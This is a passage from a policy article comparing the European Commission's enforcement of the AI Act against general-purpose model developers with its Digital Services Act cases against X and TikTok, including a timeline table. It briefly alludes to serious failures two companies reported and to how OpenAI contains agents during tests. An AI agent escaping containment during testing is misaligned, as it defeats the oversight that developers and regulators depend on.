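Four months is too short to expect a fine. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces directly, in that case against the largest online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

| Step | Digital Services Act, largest platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
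|---|---|---|
| Duties apply | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First binding commitments | August 2024, from TikTok | None |
| First fine | December 2025, €120 million for X | None |

The Commission took a little under four months to open its first platform case. If it opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken between four and six months. That would be slightly slower, even though the AI Office had already had a year of talks with the companies before enforcement began. But the AI Office has fewer staff than the Commission's platform team, which could also draw on long experience of competition cases.

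The evidence is also harder to get. Anyone with an account could see what X was showing its users, whereas the AI Office depends on developers for nearly everything it knows about their internal tests. However, the Office didn't have to search for a first case, because two companies had described serious failures to it before its powers began.

Christoph thinks the early platform cases mattered even without fines, because companies that had treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The open letter that Uuk summarised in November calls for the same approach to general-purpose AI, with the Commission moving from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The TikTok case may be a more useful precedent for the AI Office than the fine against X. TikTok's promise to withdraw a rewards scheme became legally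 binding a little over three months after the case opened. A promise from OpenAI about how it contains agents during tests could become binding similarly, and would do more for safety than a fine in 2028.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act now both cover OpenAI. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). That law's strictest duties begin four months after designation, and its maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for models. The designation gives officials another way to question OpenAI about risks to ChatGPT's users in Europe, but not about how its unreleased models behave in tests.
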